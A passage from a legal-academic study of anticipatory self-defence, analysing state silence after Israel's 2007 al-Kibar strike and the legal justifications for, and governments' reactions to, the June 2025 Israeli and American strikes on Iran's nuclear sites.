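Any government could have protested at least the bombing itself in 2007, as North Korea did. By early October, both Syria and Israel had acknowledged that Israeli aircraft had bombed Syrian territory. Karimi argues that other governments could not have reacted because Syria itself kept quiet for some weeks, but the Syrian letters he cites are dated three days after the strike, and the United States confirmed the strike two days later.

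In 2007 most governments could not judge the strike as a raid on a nuclear reactor, because Israel would not name the target and Syria denied that a reactor existed. Spector and Cohen cite an Israeli press report that Israel had shared crucial evidence with several key states. The silence of these better-informed governments is more telling than that of governments that had only newspaper reports to go on.

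The CIA briefing of April 2008 gave a detailed public account, although governments that remembered the American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had some reason to wait for the inspectors. Nabil Fahmy, an Egyptian ambassador, said in June 2008 that states in the region had kept quiet because they lacked authoritative information. He expected them to be readier to speak once the IAEA had completed its initial investigation. By 2011, when the agency published its assessment, they no longer had that excuse. Few people had doubted since 2007 that Israel carried out the raid, and Israel's acknowledgement in 2018 removed any remaining doubt.

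The first condition of the test was therefore only partly met in 2007, but clearly met by 2011. If it were the only condition in conclusion 10(3), states' silence in the years that followed would be reasonable evidence of acceptance.

### Whether anyone had to respond

The second condition is much harder to satisfy, partly because of how Syria responded. Iraq had pressed its case hard after Osirak, but Syria sent its letters and then let the matter drop, presumably because any debate about the raid would have turned into a debate about the building. Syria's reticence did not make the raid lawful, but it gave other governments an easy reason to say nothing, since diplomats seldom press a complaint harder than the country that was bombed.

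Israel's failure to offer a legal justification for the strike matters more. *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (Opinio Juris, 2018), by the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, argues that states need not react when the attacker has offered no such justification. Heller relied on the ICJ's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment. The United States had publicly given policy reasons for intervening in other countries, such as their ideology or the size of their arsenals, but had not claimed a new legal right to do so. The Court held that it had no authority to "ascribe to States legal views which they do not themselves advance". Heller reasoned that if a court may not supply Israel's legal argument, other governments can hardly have accepted that argument by staying silent.

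Heller was replying to a piece about the strike that Elena Chachko had written for the website Lawfare, and she answered him. She agreed that without an Israeli legal claim one element of customary law was missing. But she pointed out that the Commission's commentary on the second condition also refers to practices that affect the silent state's interests, not only to cases where another state has declared its legal position. On her reading, the bombing itself might have called for a reaction.

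Chachko is right that Heller's rule is too strict as he states it. Governments often protest against a bombing before anyone has explained it, and the ban on force protects all of them. But the argument from silence still fails, because it is unclear what the silent governments are supposed to have accepted. Israel could have argued that it was using its last chance to stop a Syrian bomb, that the two countries had never ended their state of war, or that Syria had forfeited protection by cheating on the NPT. These are different rules with different consequences, and Israel proposed none of them. Heller adds that Israel may have known the raid was unlawful and thought it worth doing anyway.

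A looser approach would also reward secrecy. A state that wanted to widen the right of self-defence could bomb its target, say nothing, and later cite the lack of protest as support for a legal argument that other states never had the chance to reject.

### Growing tolerance, or reluctance to take sides

The case for reading the silence as tolerance is nonetheless serious. Unlike Osirak, al-Kibar was secret, undeclared and designed for making plutonium. Chachko suggests that Syria's proximity and hostility also made it more plausible that Israel was facing its last chance to remove an existential threat. On this view, governments may be willing to consider a right to strike in such extreme circumstances, though she calls it unwise to assume that every silent state acquiesced.

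Spector and Cohen link the silence to doubts about enforcement. By September 2007 the Security Council had twice demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, but Iran had continued. Israel could expect Syria to stall inspectors, remove evidence and fortify the site if it learned that the site had been discovered. Syria's demolition of the ruins suggests that this fear was well founded. Spector and Cohen infer that states were becoming "cautiously more tolerant" of preventive force, but warn that calling the silence an endorsement would probably be an overstatement. Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, went further, saying that world opinion tacitly approved of the strike, according to Defense Daily's *Silence Signals World Approval Of Israeli Air Strike*.

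The silence has simpler explanations, however. Syria's alliance with Iran and its interference in Lebanon had left it with few friends among Arab governments, and some of them were probably glad to see it lose a reactor. A government can welcome a strike without accepting a legal rule that would permit it. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran*, Terry Gill, a specialist in the law on the use of force, attributes the lack of outcry to secrecy by both Israel and Syria, and finds no appreciable support in the episode for a new right.

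Karimi raises a more technical objection. Most lawyers regard the ban on force as a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it and can change it only by replacing it with another rule of the same rank. A replacement would need the acceptance of the international community as a whole, which nobody can safely infer from silence. This objection is stronger against anyone who claims a wholly new exception to the ban than against a lawyer who says that Article 51 always covered such cases.

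The strongest evidence against reading the silence as tolerance is that it did not last. The Non-Aligned Movement had denounced pre-emptive self-defence as recently as 2005, so Heller had assumed that it kept quiet about the strike because Israel claimed no legal right. Andrew Garwood-Gowers, who had published an academic study of the strike in 2011, corrected him in a comment below the post, pointing out that the movement's leaders had condemned the attack at their 2012 summit as "a flagrant violation of the UN Charter".

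The condemnation is limited evidence because it came late, in paragraph 176 of a very long document, at a summit that Iran hosted. Few governments would delay such a text over one paragraph in support of a fellow member. Still, it is a statement about the Charter, made on behalf of many of the same governments whose individual silence is supposed to show acceptance. A lawyer who treats their silence in 2007 as evidence must also take the 2012 condemnation into account. The condemnation also weakens Heller's explanation of the silence, because the movement spoke out even though Israel had still made no legal claim.

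### The acknowledgement of 2018

Israel formally admitted on 21 March 2018 that it had destroyed the reactor. Officials released details of the operation, and Olmert and others gave interviews about the decision. Chachko noted that none of the interviews explicitly dealt with the operation's legality. She found only one reference to a lawyer's part in approving the raid, a brief mention that the attorney general had helped draft the government's decision.

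Chachko thought Israel's admission might itself have called for a reaction from other states. The facts were unusually clear, because Israel had confirmed the target and the IAEA had already assessed it as a reactor. But Israel still did not claim self-defence, so governments had no more of a legal argument to answer than in 2007. Syria, which had never admitted building a reactor, did not respond either, according to the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Bashar Assad’s Deafening Silence*.

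The Non-Aligned Movement continued to condemn the raid after Israel admitted to it in 2018. At a summit in Baku in October 2019, the movement's leaders reaffirmed their condemnation in the same words, and its Vienna chapter read them out to the IAEA Board in September 2021. The admission could have changed the legal position only if Israel had said which rule allowed it to bomb al-Kibar and other states had then not objected to that claim.

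## The June 2025 strikes on Iran: the legal justifications

Israel gave the Security Council several legal reasons for attacking Iran in June 2025. The United States joined the attack nine days later and claimed to be defending Israel. Other governments and lawyers therefore had legal arguments to answer, as they had after Osirak. They had none to answer after Israel destroyed the reactor at al-Kibar, because Israel never gave a legal reason for that strike.

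### What Israel and the United States bombed

Israel began Operation Rising Lion in the early hours of 13 June. It hit the underground enrichment plant at Natanz and Iranian missile launchers, and killed several of Iran's most senior commanders. In the following days it damaged two centrifuge factories and an inactive heavy-water research reactor, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work. Israel reportedly also targeted Fordow, an enrichment plant buried deeper than Natanz, without damaging it.

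*United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith, 2025) cites Israel's claim that it struck eight nuclear-related facilities and more than 720 military sites, and killed about 30 commanders and 11 nuclear scientists. One estimate put the death toll in Iran at over 1,000, including more than 400 civilians. Iran fired missiles back at Israel, and some hit homes and a hospital.

Early on 22 June, American stealth bombers hit the nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz with bombs that explode deep underground. American submarines fired missiles at the surface buildings of a third site, Isfahan, reportedly because its tunnels were too deep even for those bombs. The next day Iran attacked an American base in Qatar after warning the Qataris, and that evening President Trump announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel.

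The attacks interrupted negotiations between the United States and Iran. Oman had been mediating the talks since 12 April, and another round was planned for 15 June.

### How close Iran was to a bomb

A country that can enrich uranium must still enrich it to weapons grade, build a device that will explode, and find a way to deliver it before it can attack anyone with a nuclear weapon. Israel and the United States agreed about how quickly Iran could complete the first step. Danny Danon, Israel's ambassador, told the UN Security Council on 13 June that Iran could have produced enough material for several bombs within days. American intelligence had also reported in early 2025 that Iran could turn its stock into weapons-usable uranium within days.

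The American reports were less alarming about the later steps. As Galbraith summarises them, Iran was at least a year away from fitting a nuclear warhead to a ballistic missile and had made no final decision to build a weapon. Iranian scientists were exploring an older design that was faster to build but would not have worked well on a ballistic missile. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said on 17 June that his agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to move to a nuclear weapon. Völkerrechtsblog's *Striking Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* (2025), a petition by international lawyers, relies on his statement.

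Grossi did not clear Iran, since the IAEA could not confirm that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful. The agency's Board had found Iran in noncompliance the day before Israel attacked. Iran had also enriched uranium to 60 per cent, and Britain and France saw no credible civilian reason for doing so.

Israel claimed to know more than the Americans or the inspectors. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025), the foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, told the Security Council that reliable intelligence had confirmed "in recent months" that Iran was speeding up secret work on weapons. He also mentioned a "critical development" in the weapons programme but did not explain it. The American reports were several months old by June, so they could not rule out a later Iranian decision. But a state that pleads self-defence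 has to show that the facts support its plea, and an unexplained reference to intelligence is not enough to show this.

### An imminent threat and a last window

Sa'ar's letter, sent four days after the attack began, does not mention self-defence or Article 51, as the American law professor Adil Haque pointed out on the legal website Just Security. Xu (2025), in *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain*, takes Israel's failure to notify the Council immediately as a sign that Israel knew it was not responding to an armed attack. That seems a little harsh, because Danon had defended the operation before the Council on the first day. Sa'ar then wrote that Israel was acting to defend its "very existence" and in full accordance with international law, which amounts to a plea of self-defence. But by not naming Article 51, he left Israel free to say later which version of self-defence it had meant.

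Sa'ar described an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, and said that further attacks by Iranian missiles and Iran's armed allies were also imminent. He described the operation as a last resort, taken in "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons".

Even if imminence means a last chance to act, the nuclear argument succeeds only if Iran was close to having a usable weapon and intended to attack Israel with it, and Israel would have had no later chance to stop the attack. On Iran's intent, Sa'ar quoted its Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, who had called Israel a "cancerous tumor" less than a month earlier. Danon showed the Council a photograph of a clock in Tehran that counted down the days to Israel's destruction. The clock stood at 8,411 days, or about 23 years, which is weak evidence that an attack was close,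 although no government could ignore such threats from a country with a stock of highly enriched uranium.

Another problem is that Sa'ar described the window as the last chance to stop Iran from *acquiring* a weapon. Karnavas thinks that should be enough, but Wilmshurst thinks it must be the last chance to stop an attack.

A lawyer could also try to treat the two last chances as the same by arguing that Israel would have no effective defence once Iran had a bomb. This argument works only if Iran meant to use the bomb rather than keep it as a deterrent. If Iran had not even decided to build a bomb, as American intelligence believed, Israel would have had great difficulty showing that Iran had decided to use one.

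Danon asked the Council whether Israel should have waited until Iran had assembled a bomb, mounted it on a missile and launched it. The question is a fair challenge to the strictest reading of Article 51. It is less troubling for those who accept anticipatory self-defence, because they would let Israel act well before a launch. By the American estimate, Israel still had at least a year before Iran could put a warhead on a ballistic missile.

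The best reply is that a workshop for assembling bombs is much easier to hide than an enrichment plant, so Israel might have missed the later steps. Sa'ar's letter does not make this argument. The argument would have needed some evidence that Iran was about to move the work out of reach, since otherwise a state could use it against any enrichment plant at any time.

Israel also had to show that force was necessary. Sa'ar wrote that diplomacy had "proved ineffective". The talks were going badly by June, but the next round was two days away when Israel attacked. According to Galbraith, Israel had apparently been preparing the attack for a long time and had delayed it because of the talks and in the hope of American support. If so, the timing depended at least partly on the United States, regardless of how far Iran's nuclear work had advanced.

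Israel came closest to meeting the classical test of imminence with a claim about conventional weapons. Danon told the Council that Israeli intelligence had uncovered a plan by Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas to fire missiles from five countries and then send fighters across Israel's borders, and that the plan was "nearing execution". If this was true and nothing else would have stopped the attack, most lawyers would have allowed Israel to destroy the missiles first. But Danon gave no date or evidence, and Sa'ar did not repeat the claim in his letter four days later. He wrote more generally of imminent missile and proxy attacks and of an Iranian "war plan". Even if the plan was real, it would not have justified bombing Natanz, because the attackers would not have needed enriched uranium.

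Sa'ar also said that Iran planned to produce 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years. That is a serious military threat to a small country, but the doctrine of anticipatory self-defence does not cover a danger that is still growing, such as a three-year production plan.

### A war already under way

A state that is still repelling one attack does not have to wait until the next is imminent. If Israel and Iran were already at war before June 2025, and the war had never ended, Israel could avoid most of the argument about how soon Iran could have built a nuclear weapon. Israel's main evidence of an ongoing war was that Iran had fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at it in April and October 2024.

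It is unclear whether Israel made this argument in June. Sa'ar did refer to "this ongoing armed conflict", but in a passage about how carefully Israel was choosing its targets, and by then the two countries had been exchanging fire for four days. The United States was clearer in its letter of 27 June, which described Israel's attack of 13 June as "the latest stage of this international armed conflict".

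Lawyers have defended broad and narrow versions of the continuing-war argument. The broad version draws on Yoram Dinstein, who used a similar theory to defend the Osirak raid. On this view, once a war has begun, a state may fight until it has destroyed its enemy's capacity to fight, and only humanitarian law limits what it does. Xu objects that the law on the use of force still applies after a war starts, and that a state must justify a major escalation separately.

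Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, two Israeli international lawyers, defended the narrow version in *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, which Just Security published on 15 June. They rejected any right to preventive self-defence. In the text on the Israel Democracy Institute's website, they noted that Israel had not yet offered a clear legal argument and suggested that its strikes could be understood as starting a new phase of an existing conflict. As Galbraith explains this view, Israel already had a right of self-defence because it was in an armed conflict, but its strikes still had to be necessary and proportionate.

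Either version works only if the conflict of 2024 continued until June 2025 and Israel was the defender in it. Both points are disputable. After October 2024, neither country openly attacked the other for more than seven months. Iran's missile attacks in 2024 had followed Israel's killing of Iranian officials or allies, and Israel had then bombed Iran twice, so each government could claim that the other attacked first.

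Michael Schmitt, an American authority on the law of armed conflict, thinks the gap matters. In a passage quoted by Xu, he accepts a continuing right of self-defence where the fighting has been "relatively uninterrupted". But he considers targeting nuclear sites after a lull a significant shift in the conflict, and says lawyers should reassess whether it has a legal basis.

He is right to ask for a new justification. Otherwise Iran could also lawfully have bombed Israel's Dimona reactor on 12 June, just as Dinstein's theory would have allowed Iraq to bomb it in 1981.

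### Iran's responsibility for its allies' attacks

Israel's claim to be under continuing attack was stronger if Iran was responsible for its allies' attacks. Hamas had invaded southern Israel on 7 October 2023, Hezbollah and the Houthis of Yemen had then joined in, and the war in Gaza was still going on in June 2025. Sa'ar wrote that Iran gave such groups money, weapons, training and guidance, and that it was "substantially involved" in their attacks.

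He took that phrase from the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, which covers a state that sends armed bands to attack another country or is substantially involved in such an attack. The ICJ applied this provision in its *Nicaragua* judgment, but held that supplying rebels with weapons and other support is not in itself an armed attack. Israel would therefore have to show that Iran had done more than arm and pay its allies, for example by helping to plan or direct particular attacks.

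Under the Court's stricter test for attribution, a group's acts count as the state's own only if the state had "effective control" of the operation. Zipperstein and Tucker, in *The Legality of Operation "Rising Lion"*, expect Iran's defenders to argue that Iran had no such control over the attack of 7 October. Israel does not need to meet this test if it can prove Iran's substantial involvement, but that would still require evidence about operations, and Sa'ar's letter contains only general assertions.

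Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), an essay published after Israel and the United States had attacked Iran again, looks back on this argument. Its writers had concluded in 2025 that the nuclear threat was not imminent enough to justify an attack, but they accepted that Israel was defending itself against an attack already in progress, because Iran had been substantially involved in its allies' aggression since October 2023. They treated the nuclear danger as an important factor in deciding whether the operation was necessary and proportionate.

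This is the most coherent defence of Operation Rising Lion, because it begins with attacks that actually happened. It is weakest on the choice of targets, since destroying centrifuges at Natanz would not stop a rocket from Gaza or Yemen. Xu also argues that the allied groups' attacks had diminished by mid-2025 and that Israel bombed Iran's own nuclear and military sites rather than the groups' bases. That objection is weaker against Israel's strikes on the Revolutionary Guards, the Iranian force that ran the network of allies, but very strong against the strikes on nuclear sites.

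The essay can justify those strikes only by relying again on a nuclear threat that, by its own account, could not have justified force alone. If a proportionate response could address a separate future danger as well as the attack under way, a country that had suffered some rocket fire could use that fire to justify destroying the other side's whole nuclear programme.

### The American claim to be defending Israel

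At first the United States distanced itself from Israel's action. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it "unilateral", and on 13 June an American delegate told the Council that "Israel advised us" that the action was necessary for self-defence, without saying whether Washington agreed. Nine days later the United States itself bombed Iran. Shea (2025), the acting American representative, said in *Remarks by Ambassador Dorothy Shea at a UNSC Briefing* that it had acted to aid Israel under the "inherent right of collective self-defense". She set out the claim more fully in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025), which does cite Article 51.

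In collective self-defence, the state receiving help must have its own right to use force and must have asked for the help. The request is not a serious difficulty here. Shea's letter mentions only "close coordination" with Israel, but Israel had urged Washington to join because the United States had bombs that might reach Fordow. The United Nations' *United States Bombing of Iran's Nuclear Facilities Marks 'Perilous Turn'* reports that Danon thanked the Americans at the Council's meeting on 22 June.

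Israel's own right to self-defence is much more doubtful. Galbraith explains that the United States could lawfully help Israel only if Israel was acting in lawful self-defence when it bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Otherwise, the United States was helping an aggressor.

The missiles that Iran had been firing at Israel since 13 June do not solve this problem if Israel started the war illegally. In that case, Iran was entitled to defend itself, and an aggressor cannot claim self-defence against its victim's lawful response. Xu considers the argument that Iran lost this protection by hitting homes and a hospital. Deliberate attacks on civilians would be war crimes, but they would not make Israel's first strike lawful. Bombing Fordow also would not have stopped any of the missiles.

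Shea's letter does not make this argument. It mentions Iran's missile attacks of 2024 but not those of June 2025, and emphasises that the American strikes were directed "solely against the Iranian nuclear programme". So the United States did not rely on the only Iranian attack that was undoubtedly in progress when it acted.

The letter is mostly about what Iran might do with a bomb. Shea never called an attack imminent. She wrote of a "potential nuclear device", and argued from Iran's record that it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume Iran would never use one. This is very close to an argument for preventive force, although she presented it as collective self-defence. She also wrote that the strikes had advanced "vital United States interests", which Article 51 does not recognise as a reason for using force.

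Shea added that the United States was protecting its own citizens, and cited attacks by Iran and its allied militias on American forces in Iraq and Syria. As a separate claim of individual self-defence, this is weaker than the claim about Israel, because the attacks were in the past, the United States had already responded with force and reported it to the Council, and the attacks had not involved the nuclear sites.

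In 1981 the United States condemned the Osirak raid mainly because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Shea seemed to have that standard in mind when she wrote that "peaceful measures were exhausted" because Iran would not negotiate in good faith or limit its enrichment. But she also wrote that the United States "remains committed to pursuing a deal". Three days before the strikes, Trump said he would decide within two weeks whether to bomb. Iran told the Council that it had been preparing for the 15 June talks when Israel attacked. In a reply circulated by the UN Security Council (2025), Iran called the American claim of collective self-defence "legally unfounded".

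### Where the scholars disagreed

Most international lawyers who wrote about the strikes thought them unlawful. Marko Milanovic, a specialist in the use of force, published one of the first assessments within hours of Israel's attack. Middle East Eye quotes him as concluding that Israel's use of force was, on the known facts, "almost certainly illegal". He accepted a reading of Article 51 that allows force against an imminent attack as well as an actual one, but argued that Israel faced neither. He added that most lawyers regard a wider right of prevention as untenable.

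The fifteen scholars who had signed the Völkerrechtsblog petition by 1 July, including a former Iranian representative to the IAEA, took a stricter view. They held that Article 51 requires an actual armed attack and that the *Caroline* test is obsolete, but said the strikes would have failed that test too. The petition is less convincing on humanitarian law because it relies on Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, which neither covers enrichment plants nor binds Israel, the United States or Iran.

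Terry Gill, writing for the Lieber Institute, also found that neither country's strikes qualified as self-defence under Article 51. He then asked whether the aim of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons might justify them instead, or at least reduce the attackers' responsibility.

Schmitt was the most prominent scholar open to the last-chance argument. According to the crossroads essay in Just Security, he was willing to consider that Operation Rising Lion could be lawful anticipatory self-defence. Before the 2026 war, however, he and two colleagues wrote that no similar justification for attacking Iran still existed.

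Commentators more sympathetic to Israel disagreed about which argument worked. The crossroads essay accepted that an attack was continuing but rejected the claim of imminence. Schmitt was open to the claim of imminence but doubted that the earlier fighting could justify a new campaign against nuclear sites. The choice of argument also matters for other countries, because a state could use the last-chance argument against a nuclear programme in a country it had never fought, but could use the continuing-war argument only if the two were already exchanging fire.

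## The June 2025 strikes on Iran: how states and the Security Council reacted

The Security Council held emergency meetings on 13, 20 and 22 June 2025 but adopted no resolution on the strikes on Iran, whereas all fifteen members had voted to condemn the strike on Osirak. Governments gave their views on the Iran strikes in speeches, press statements and joint declarations. Some called the strikes unlawful, some urged restraint without discussing the law, some affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, and a few welcomed the strikes.

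There seems to be no reliable count of how many governments took each view. The closest is Galbraith's list of states that doubted or denied the legality of the American bombing at the Council's meeting on 22 June: Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia, Sierra Leone and Iran itself. She finds that only Israel clearly supported the bombing. But her list covers only that meeting, and she doesn't explain how she decided which speeches to include.

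Such rules would matter because many speeches fit more than one category. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a campaign group, listed China under "States Supporting a Diplomatic Solution" in its summary of the same meeting, but also recorded that China condemned the United States for undermining international law. Both descriptions are fair, so any total would depend on which one the person counting chose.

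### Governments that called the strikes unlawful

Russia told the Council on 22 June that American leaders had shown "wholesale disregard" for international law and the UN Charter. This legal claim is general, and Russia's own invasion of Ukraine makes it hard to treat as evidence of sincere belief. China's foreign ministry said the same day that the bombing seriously violated the Charter.

Pakistan and Algeria gave more specific legal reasons. According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, Pakistan's representative said that targeting nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards was a clear breach of international law. Algeria's representative said that any armed attack on nuclear facilities "dedicated to peaceful purposes" violates the Charter, international law and the IAEA Statute. Algeria's statement almost repeats the wording of the General Conference's resolution 444 of 1985.

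The two tests could give different results for the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Pakistan's would protect them because they were under safeguards, whatever Iran meant to do with the uranium. Algeria's would protect them only if Iran's programme was peaceful, which Israel and the United States denied and the IAEA could not confirm. Both governments relied on a special rule for nuclear sites, which does not by itself defeat a claim of self-defence.

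Sierra Leone's delegate said that the United States had acted without the Council's authorisation and without clearly invoking self-defence "in response to an imminent attack". The United States had invoked collective self-defence at that meeting, but had not called an Iranian attack imminent. Sierra Leone had applied much the same standard to the Osirak strike in 1981, and both times it left room for anticipatory self-defence.

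Iraq, whose reactor Israel had bombed in 1981, said that targeting nuclear facilities set a dangerous precedent and could spread radiation into Iraqi territory. These objections were mainly political. Iraq's explicit legal complaint, according to the official summary, was that repeated violations of its airspace had breached its sovereignty and the UN Charter. Iraq could make that complaint even if the strikes on Iran were lawful, so the complaint is weaker evidence of Iraq's view of self-defence than the country's place on Galbraith's list suggests.

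Many governments outside the Council also condemned the strikes on legal grounds. On 13 June, Saudi Arabia, Iran's regional rival, called Israel's attack a clear violation of international law. By contrast, Arab states had been silent about the strike on al-Kibar. Brazil condemned both the Israeli and the American strikes as violations of Iran's sovereignty and of international law. After the American strikes, Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, said that international law prohibits attacks on nuclear power plants. This legal claim was weak because none of the three sites the Americans had bombed was a power plant.

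France's legal objection was notable because France is an American ally with a permanent seat on the Council. President Emmanuel Macron affirmed Israel's right to defend itself on 13 June. Ten days later, in Oslo, he separated the political question from the legal one, saying that one could regard the aim of neutralising Iran's nuclear sites as legitimate but that the American strikes had no legal framework.

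SIPRI, a peace-research institute in Stockholm, disputes even the claim that the strikes were legitimate, because the attackers struck a member of the NPT with a right to peaceful nuclear energy. Macron sympathised with the purpose of the strikes but would not call them lawful, which is more useful than plain condemnation for establishing what states think the law is.

### Governments that urged restraint

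Several Council members made political statements that avoided saying whether the strikes were lawful. Britain's representative said on 22 June that the "foremost priority must now be to support de-escalation", and noted that her country had taken no part in the Israeli or American strikes. South Korea said military means alone could not resolve the crisis. Denmark urged Iran to resume negotiations, and France's delegate, speaking the day before Macron's remarks in Oslo, asked Iran not to retaliate.

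Britain's reticence is the most notable, because in 1981 it had given the Council a clear legal reason for condemning the Osirak raid. In 2025 the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, said only that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon and that the United States had acted to reduce the threat. The Foreign Secretary, David Lammy, repeatedly declined in a BBC interview to say whether the American strikes were legal. His refusal is poor evidence that Britain had abandoned its earlier view of the law, because a government convinced that its closest ally had acted lawfully would have little reason to avoid the question.

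Kuwait, speaking for the six Gulf monarchies, called for an immediate end to military action. This too was a political request, although several of them had individually condemned Israel's attack in legal terms the week before. They may have found it easier to accuse Israel than the United States, which had bases on their territory.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was also cautious. In the United Nations' *Bombing of Iranian Nuclear Facilities ‘Marks Perilous Turn in Region Already Reeling’*, he recalled that he had repeatedly condemned any military escalation in the Middle East. He reminded governments of their duties under the Charter but did not say that the United States had breached them. Kofi Annan, by contrast, condemned the 2003 invasion of Iraq as illegal, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Preemptive and Preventive Wars*. A Secretary-General's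 opinion carries some authority, but it is not *opinio juris*, because he does not speak for a state.

### Governments that affirmed Israel's right to defend itself

Germany's Chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said on 13 June that Israel had the right to defend its existence and the safety of its citizens. Macron and the leaders of several other Western countries used similar words. Because every state has a right of self-defence under Article 51, a government can affirm Israel's right without endorsing the strikes as lawful. The disputed question is whether Israel was exercising that right when it bombed Natanz.

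An aggressor cannot plead self-defence against its victim's lawful response. A government that affirmed Israel's right to defend itself while Israel and Iran were exchanging fire therefore seems to have assumed that Israel was not the aggressor, or not to have thought the matter through. This applies even to governments that may have been thinking of the missiles Iran was firing at Israeli cities. The statements are best read as political support expressed in legal language.

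### Governments that endorsed the strikes

Israel's ambassador told the Council that the American action was "a necessity" and "a righteous act". Necessity is one of the tests for self-defence, but his argument was mostly moral and political. He compared Iran's nuclear programme to a loaded gun and said the United States had removed the greatest threat to the free world.

Australia gave one of the clearest endorsements by a state that had not taken part in the attacks. Its Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the world had long agreed Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, and that "we support action to prevent that—that is what this is." This is a political claim, since most governments opposed an Iranian bomb but had not agreed that any state could use force to prevent one.

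The foreign minister, Penny Wong, cited the IAEA's finding that Iran was not complying with its obligations. This is closer to a legal argument, but a finding of noncompliance does not authorise military strikes. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, both ministers avoided direct answers when reporters asked whether the strikes were legal. The institute also notes that Albanese warned in March 2003 that supporting pre-emptive American strikes would change "forever the way that international politics works".

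On 17 June, Merz went further than his statement of 13 June, telling German television that Israel was doing the "dirty work" for everyone. After the American bombing, he said he saw no reason to criticise what Israel or the United States had done. He gave no legal ground for the strikes in either remark, and the first suggests that he did not think one was needed.

NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte told reporters on 23 June that he would not agree that the American strikes were against international law. He cited the danger of an Iranian bomb but did not explain how Article 51 applied. NATO's 32 members had not adopted this view, and the president of one member, France, said the same day that the strikes had no legal basis.

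An article in ANU Reporter warned that other states might read the lack of widespread condemnation as endorsing such strikes. The concern is reasonable, because governments cite earlier uses of force as precedents. But support changes the law only if it expresses *opinio juris*, the belief that the law permits or requires the conduct, and Albanese and Wong carefully avoided saying that the strikes were lawful.

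### Joint statements and the states behind them

On 16 June the G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, called Iran the main source of instability and terror in the region, and asked for de-escalation. Galbraith notes that President Trump debated whether to sign the statement before signing it. The statement came six days before the American strikes, so nobody can cite it as approval of them. The leaders referred to a legal right of self-defence, but they did not say that Israel's attack met the requirements of Article 51.

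Japan signed the G7 statement three days after its foreign minister had condemned Israel's attack as completely unacceptable while diplomacy was under way. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because Japan had objected mainly to the use of force during negotiations, much as it had in 1981. But the G7 statement alone gives a very misleading picture of Japan's first reaction. After the American strikes, Japan's government said it was difficult to reach a definite legal assessment.

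On 26 June, the European Union's leaders called on all parties to show restraint and respect international law, but did not say that anyone had broken it. The Union did not repeat the objection to preventive strikes that its forerunner, the European Community, had made after Osirak, probably because its members, including France and Germany, disagreed about how far to criticise the attackers.

Muslim-majority states were more willing to take a legal position. Outlook India's *Global Reactions To Israel’s Strikes on Iran* counts 21 of them in one bloc. Their foreign ministers issued a joint statement in mid-June that condemned Israel's attacks and said that targeting nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards violates international law. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Pakistan were among the signatories. The 57-member Organisation of Islamic Cooperation also condemned Israel's aggression when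 its foreign ministers met in Istanbul later that month.

Some of the same governments condemned Iran when it fired missiles at the American base in Qatar on 23 June. Qatar told the Security Council that the attack was a "blatant violation" of its sovereignty, international law and the Charter, and criticised Israel's escalation in the same letter. Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and Oman supported Qatar. These governments applied the ban on force to both sides instead of following their alliances, which makes their position more persuasive as a statement of law.

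The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes China, Russia, Iran, Pakistan and India, condemned Israel by name on 14 June and called its attacks a gross violation of international law and the UN Charter. India said the same day that it had not taken part in the discussions on the text. In its own statement, India had expressed concern and asked both sides to avoid escalation, but had not given a legal view.

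Three weeks later, on 6 July, India joined a declaration by the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies founded by Brazil, Russia, India and China. The declaration condemned the strikes on Iran as a violation of international law and the UN Charter, and said that attacks on peaceful, safeguarded nuclear facilities broke international law and the IAEA's resolutions. It named neither Israel nor the United States, which presumably made it easier for India and the United Arab Emirates to accept. On 1 September, however, India also joined a Shanghai Cooperation Organisation declaration that named both countries.

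India's record shows why it is risky to treat an organisation's statement as if each member had made it individually. Governments sign long declarations for many reasons, and India had close ties with Israel, Iran and the United States. Still, a state that joins a text calling the strikes illegal cannot easily claim later that it thought them lawful. The Non-Aligned Movement condemned the attacks, consistent with its repeated criticism of the al-Kibar raid, but this is similarly weak evidence of what any one of its roughly 120 members would have said alone.

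### The draft resolution

On 22 June Iran asked the Council to condemn the aggression under Chapter VII of the Charter and to take enforcement measures against Israel and the United States. Russia, China and Pakistan circulated a much milder draft resolution the same day, whose main demand was an immediate and unconditional ceasefire. Dawn's *Pakistan outlines contents of UNSC draft resolution* (2025) reports that the Pakistani ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, also listed restraint, the urgent protection of civilians and a diplomatic settlement of the nuclear question acceptable to all parties.

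His four points left out the most contentious part of the draft, its condemnation of the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, which Reuters reported in *UN Security Council meets on Iran* (2025) after seeing the text. The draft did not name the attackers, according to ThePrint's *Iran allies China, Russia, Pakistan draft UN resolution seeking immediate ceasefire*, though any reader would have known which countries it meant. The sponsors may have hoped that members unwilling to accuse the United States would vote for a general condemnation along with a ceasefire.

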